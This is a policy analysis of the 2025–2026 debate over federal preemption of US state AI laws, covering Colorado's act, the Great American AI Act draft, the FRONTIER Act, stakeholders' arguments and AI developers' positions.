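The act was never enforced. Legislators had postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, before the suit by X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, led to the agreed pause in April. On May 14, Gov. Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

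The court had not ruled on whether the 2024 act was constitutional, and it probably never will, because Colorado has now replaced the duties the suit challenged. It is unclear how much the suit contributed to that change. Polis had signed the original act with reservations, and legislators had been trying to rewrite it since before the task force existed, though the suit probably made them move faster.

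### The White House asks Congress for a law

The White House published its legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists seven priorities on which the administration wanted Congress to act or refrain from acting, starting with protecting children. The recommendations, which have no legal force, again called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Meanwhile, Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, had drafted her own national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Manatt thought it unlikely to advance as written.

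A bipartisan proposal, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, followed on June 4. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption, and eventually persuaded Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had helped convince her. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) announced that two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed the draft.

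### What the June draft would do

The draft's three-year ban on state laws about AI development would cover existing laws as well as new ones. States could still regulate how people use AI systems or offer them to the public, and they could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud. People could still sue under the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expected the greatest effect on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. All three require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

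Other laws would be harder to classify. A state could clearly require a company to tell users they are talking to a chatbot. But if it required the company to train the chatbot not to encourage self-harm, a court would have to decide whether the rule regulated the product or its development. Many state laws also combine duties for developers with duties for the businesses that use their systems, as Colorado's 2024 act did.

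Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft comes with federal rules for the companies it frees from state ones, which also makes it safer under *Murphy v. NCAA*. The duties concern frontier models, which the draft defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists the main ones:

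- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire a federally licensed auditor to check it.
- Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they released it.
- They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
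- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop them.

Much of this comes from the state laws the draft would displace. Some of the federal rules would be weaker than the states'. New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and their maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million. The audits would be new for California and New York, though Illinois's bill also required them. The sponsors' summary applies the three-year limit only to the preemption clause, so if Congress did nothing more, developers could eventually face state rules on top of the federal ones.

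Nextgov/FCW's June story accurately explains the audits, the safety plans and the new role for the Commerce Department's AI center. It leaves out the fines and the deadlines for reporting incidents, which help show what companies would have to accept in return for preemption. It does report that the House Democrats' own commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", which is a serious political obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, so the sponsors could not count on its support either.

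### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it had five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the bill would displace fewer state laws than the draft and give the federal government more power over developers.

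| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Time limit on preemption | Three years | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
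| Outside checks | Licensed auditor for those developers | Annual audit; ongoing assessment by a licensed auditor for the very largest |
| Emergency powers | None in the sponsors' summary | Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. Trahan's office said in July that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But a court might read "new" as covering only duties that states impose after the federal law takes effect. California could then keep enforcing SB 53. The sponsors could remove the ambiguity by naming the state laws in the bill.

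Congress has made little progress since. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won the House in November and take control in January 2027. H.R. 9925 will lapse and need to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3.

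On November 19, Trahan's office published a summary calling for a major change, "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. If the revised bill kept the June draft's 15-day deadline, New York could probably keep its 72-hour rule. California could also pass a stricter law at any time. The change might win over Democrats who disliked the June draft, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. The bill would also still need the signature of a president who wants a single national standard.

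## The arguments of states, industry and federal officials

Most supporters of preemption mainly object that AI rules differ from state to state, so a federal floor would not satisfy them. They argue that states, left alone, will pass conflicting laws, that complying with all of them will be expensive, especially for small companies, and that the expense will help China. They conclude that Congress should set one rule. Thierer of the R Street Institute makes this whole argument, while others stress one part. McCormick said at GovExec's July 2025 summit that a company facing 50 sets of rules would need "an entire department" to keep track of them, Route Fifty reported. Cruz and the trade association NetChoice emphasized the burden on small businesses.

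Some Democrats also worry about differing state rules. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, quoted complaints about them from three Democratic governors: Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York. Polis had also endorsed the idea of a moratorium, which would have suspended his own state's AI Act.

### How many laws there are, and whether they conflict

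Thierer told Nextgov/FCW in May 2025 that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending in the states, and the White House used the same figure in its draft order. Most bills never become law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills introduced that year and 144 enacted. Of the new laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 bound only government bodies, and 27 required nothing of anyone. Only 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, about one for every 43 bills introduced. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) disputes the 1,000-bill argument, citing a tracker limited to general rules for private companies. By July 2025, the tracker listed 56 bills, six of which had passed.

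The number of state AI laws is not growing as fast as the number of bills. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier.

Even 28 laws can conflict, and some do. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes an Illinois law that allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, which rules out therapy by chatbot. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and keep users' data private, and it gives makers that adopt certain policies a legal defense. A startup could not comply with both laws by building one product to the stricter standard, because it could not sell a therapy chatbot in Illinois at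 all. Engine, which lobbies for startups, says this kind of inconsistency troubles its members more than any single rule.

Laws on the most powerful models have diverged less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. That could change. Illinois's bill calls for annual outside audits, but a Massachusetts Senate proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

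### What compliance costs

Supporters of preemption have produced several cost figures, but none of them measures the cost of having different rules in different states.

ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That estimate covers one set of European rules and does not measure how much a second state's law would add to the cost of complying with the first. The added cost might be very small if both states accept the same risk assessment, but it might be as high as the first if they require different tests.

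Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Nobody can test the projection, because Colorado replaced the act before enforcing it. It is also evidence against the act's content rather than against state lawmaking. If Congress had imposed the same duties on the whole country, the total cost would presumably have been much higher. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* draws on a more neutral source, an impact assessment that California commissioned from outside economists, but that assessment also covers only one state's rules.

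The Chamber also found that 65 percent of small business owners worried about the costs of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 points in a year, CIO Dive reported. The survey result doesn't show whether those costs are high.

It is still plausible that small companies suffer most. A legal review costs about the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, and Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that the largest companies can treat it as a routine expense. But most startups do not have to worry about California's frontier-model law, SB 53, and are more likely to run into rules on chatbots, health care or pricing. The FRONTIER Act would displace laws like SB 53 and leave most of the other rules in place, so it would do little for the small companies that its supporters say they want to help.

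### China, and what the one rule would be

Thierer warned Congress that a patchwork would hurt the United States in its race with China, and said heavy regulation had devastated Europe's digital economy. But most of the EU's major technology laws apply in all 27 member countries, so companies there already have the single rulebook that Thierer wants for America. If those laws have done damage, it is probably because they are strict. The Fortune article, by contrast, praises China for its unified national rules, while acknowledging that they are not light. One side's examples of uniform systems therefore include both Europe, which fell behind, and China, which is catching up.

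None of the supporters quoted in the news stories estimated how much any state law had slowed an American AI company. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) judged that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers or users of AI, and that the fear of overregulation was therefore speculative. Bullock still took the fear seriously because a bad early rule can be hard to undo.

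Cruz also objected that state AI laws would give "the Left a backdoor" for its social agenda. This objection is to the laws' content, so it would presumably apply just as much if all fifty states passed the same ones.

The 2025 moratorium did not include a single national rule. Thierer defended it as a way to give the market time to grow, but his September testimony offered Congress a more detailed alternative. Under this plan, Congress would take over regulation of frontier models, partly because federal officials have technical expertise and classified information that states lack, and would stop states from requiring bias audits before anyone had been harmed. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws and set rules for AI in policing, schools and elections. The argument about conflicting rules supports this plan better than it supported the moratorium, though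 the plan would not settle the conflict between Illinois and Utah over therapy chatbots unless Congress also wrote a rule for those chatbots.

### The case against

Opponents first answered that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nextgov/FCW that the moratorium would put AI in a "lawless and unaccountable zone". That was an exaggeration, because general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already cover AI, as Thierer noted, quoting the Massachusetts attorney general's office. But general laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they may not require the warning that would have prevented the harm. Utah's AI law, for example, requires therapists to tell patients when they are talking to a machine, which no ordinary fraud law does.

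Seventeen Republican governors (2025) cited Utah's disclosure rule and Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people as examples in their letter of June 27, 2025. They accepted that the country was competing with China over AI but said it should not sacrifice people's health and safety to win. They wrote that the provision would stop states from regulating AI "in any way", overlooking its exception for general laws. On June 26, groups representing states, cities and counties sent congressional leaders a joint letter of opposition, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs. In November, as Congress considered preemption again, 36 attorneys general wrote that states had already passed targeted laws against scams and deepfakes, according to NAAG (2025), their national association.

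The governors also called states "laboratories of democracy", where lawmakers can try out a rule before the whole country adopts it. Events since then support this view fairly well. No other state enacted a law like Colorado's in 2025, and Colorado gave it up. New York adopted a law similar to California's more modest one on frontier models, and members of Congress then borrowed from both.

Thierer replied that states don't work as laboratories when the largest ones in effect decide for everyone. After the Senate vote, he predicted that California and New York would now set a "very heavy-handed" standard for the nation, Route Fifty reported. He had a point about laws on how companies develop AI models. A safety plan that a developer publishes to satisfy California is public in Texas too, though Texans had no vote on California's law. His argument is weaker for laws on how people use AI, since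 a company can show a notice only to customers in the state that requires it. The California and New York laws have also been milder so far than he predicted.

His reply is also in tension with the complaint about a patchwork, because if every company follows the strictest state's law, each faces one demanding rule rather than 50 conflicting ones. Both problems can exist at once if they involve different laws.

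Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, cited social media, where lawmakers stalled for a decade and people still live with the results. Thierer cited the industry's earlier history, when Congress left the internet largely alone in the 1990s and American companies came to dominate it. Light regulation may well have led to both the problems Carson described and the success Thierer described.

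Bullock's comparison with electricity is more useful because it concerns who should regulate. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress did not act until 1935, after courts had ruled that states could not regulate wholesale sales across state lines. It took over those sales and left local ones to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line sensibly in the 1880s. Bullock concludes that Congress should displace state AI laws a few at a time, and only where it has decided on its own policy. For instance, a federal rule protecting AI whistleblowers would displace state whistleblower rules for AI but not state laws on self-driving cars.

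### Who would accept a federal standard

Many of the moratorium's opponents did not oppose preemption itself. Hall objected to blocking the states "in the absence of federal protections", and Carson objected to blocking them before Congress had passed significant rules. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for Carson's group, Haykel (2025) granted that preemption could spare small companies high costs and help American firms compete. These groups could in principle support a strong federal law that overrode state laws.

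State officials were less willing to give up their powers, but few ruled out a federal role. The governors said they could not support a provision that took away "states' powers to protect our citizens", and a strict federal standard might do that as surely as a moratorium. The attorneys general asked to develop rules with the federal government. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported on December 2 that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states kept control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

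At the same event, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, said that preemption was not an end in itself and that companies wanted a harmonized national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Both could support a national law, but they would disagree about whether a state could later go beyond it.

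### Utah's office and sandbox

Utah is a difficult case for supporters of the moratorium because its AI program is meant to help companies. The state has an office of AI policy and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under relaxed rules while the state studies the effects. Fiefia, who spent five years at Google, said in 2025 that the moratorium would freeze this work. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, signed the letter against the moratorium. Thierer, however, testified that states should keep running sandboxes under preemption.

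Fiefia's warning was too strong for some parts of the program and right about others. An office that studies AI and advises legislators does not regulate anyone, so the House text would not have affected it. The sandbox probably had a good claim to the exception for laws that make AI easier to use, but that exception did not cover laws that put special documentation or data-handling requirements on AI. If Utah had let a company test a mental health chatbot on the condition that it report every case in which a user mentioned suicide, a court might have treated the condition as a forbidden requirement, or it might have held that a company that volunteers for a test is not being regulated.

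The state's AI Policy Act was in more danger. Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void it, because the act requires disclosures and creates civil liability for AI-related consumer harms. Without such rules to relax, the sandbox would have had less to offer companies, although it could still have relaxed general rules such as those on professional licensing. The act expires on July 1, 2027 unless legislators renew it, and a ten-year ban on enforcement would have left them with little evidence on which to decide.

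Under the Senate text, Utah could have avoided all this by turning down the new broadband money. The FRONTIER Act would probably not affect the sandbox either. It would more likely block a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which Fiefia withdrew in 2026 and plans to reintroduce.

### Whom the stories quote

The table gives this report's count of the people and groups quoted for or against federal action in six of the stories. The count treats a joint statement as one source and excludes quotations from bills and orders.

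| Story | Against | For |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 4: Rep. Jan Schakowsky, Alex Whitaker (NASCIO), Hall, Carson | 1: Thierer |
| Senate vote, July 2025 | 3: Blackburn, Markey, Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology) | 1: Cruz |
| Possible return of the moratorium, July 2025 | 3: state legislators' association, 17 governors, Fiefia | 2: Thierer, ALFA Institute |
| McCormick's promise, July 2025 | 1: 17 governors | 1: McCormick |
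| Draft order, November 2025 | 1: Sacha Haworth (Tech Oversight Project) | 1: Thierer |
| Signed order, December 2025 | 2: Rep. Zoe Lofgren, Haworth | 3: Kristian Stout (International Center for Law & Economics), Jason Oxman (Information Technology Industry Council), Patrick Hedger (NetChoice) |
| Total | 14 | 9 |

The result depends on how one counts. Counting each source once across all six stories gives 12 to 7. Treating the draft and signed orders as sources for the administration gives 14 to 11. The split is 9 to 4 in the four stories with good evidence of a Nextgov/FCW origin, and 5 to 5 in the two credited to Route Fifty alone.

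The labels also oversimplify people's positions. Route Fifty reported that Lofgren criticized the order but called for a federal standard, while Stout welcomed the order but wanted states to keep their powers over consumer protection and privacy.

Six stories are too few to establish bias. They make up only about half of the coverage, and one more story that included three trade groups would shift the balance. Opposition to the moratorium was broad, so a fair reporter could easily have found more critics than supporters. A case for bias would require comparing all of Nextgov/FCW's stories with other outlets' reports on the same events and knowing who had declined to comment.

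### What AI developers asked for

None of the 23 quotations comes from a company that develops leading AI models, although critics in the stories often described the moratorium as a favor to such companies. Carson called it a "giveaway to Big Tech", and Markey said much the same in Route Fifty's report on the Senate vote. The stories would have been more informative with the companies' positions, which differed.

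Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for narrower preemption that would protect companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. That August, OpenAI (2025) suggested in a letter to California that the state could reduce duplication without preemption by treating a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

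By 2026 both companies wanted federal rules in place before state laws were preempted. OpenAI (2026) backed the California, New York and Illinois measures as steps toward a national standard, but wanted a comprehensive federal framework, if Congress passed one, to displace state laws on the same frontier risks. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could create a national standard in practice by copying one another's laws.

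Anthropic (2026) set stricter conditions for preemption. It argued that Congress should preempt state laws only if it passed a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals on catastrophic risk, and only for the specific functions that regime took over. Courts, it said, should resolve doubts in favor of the states. Under its proposal, a company that followed the federal rules could still face lawsuits under state law, whereas OpenAI's March 2025 proposal had included protection from liability.

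In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.
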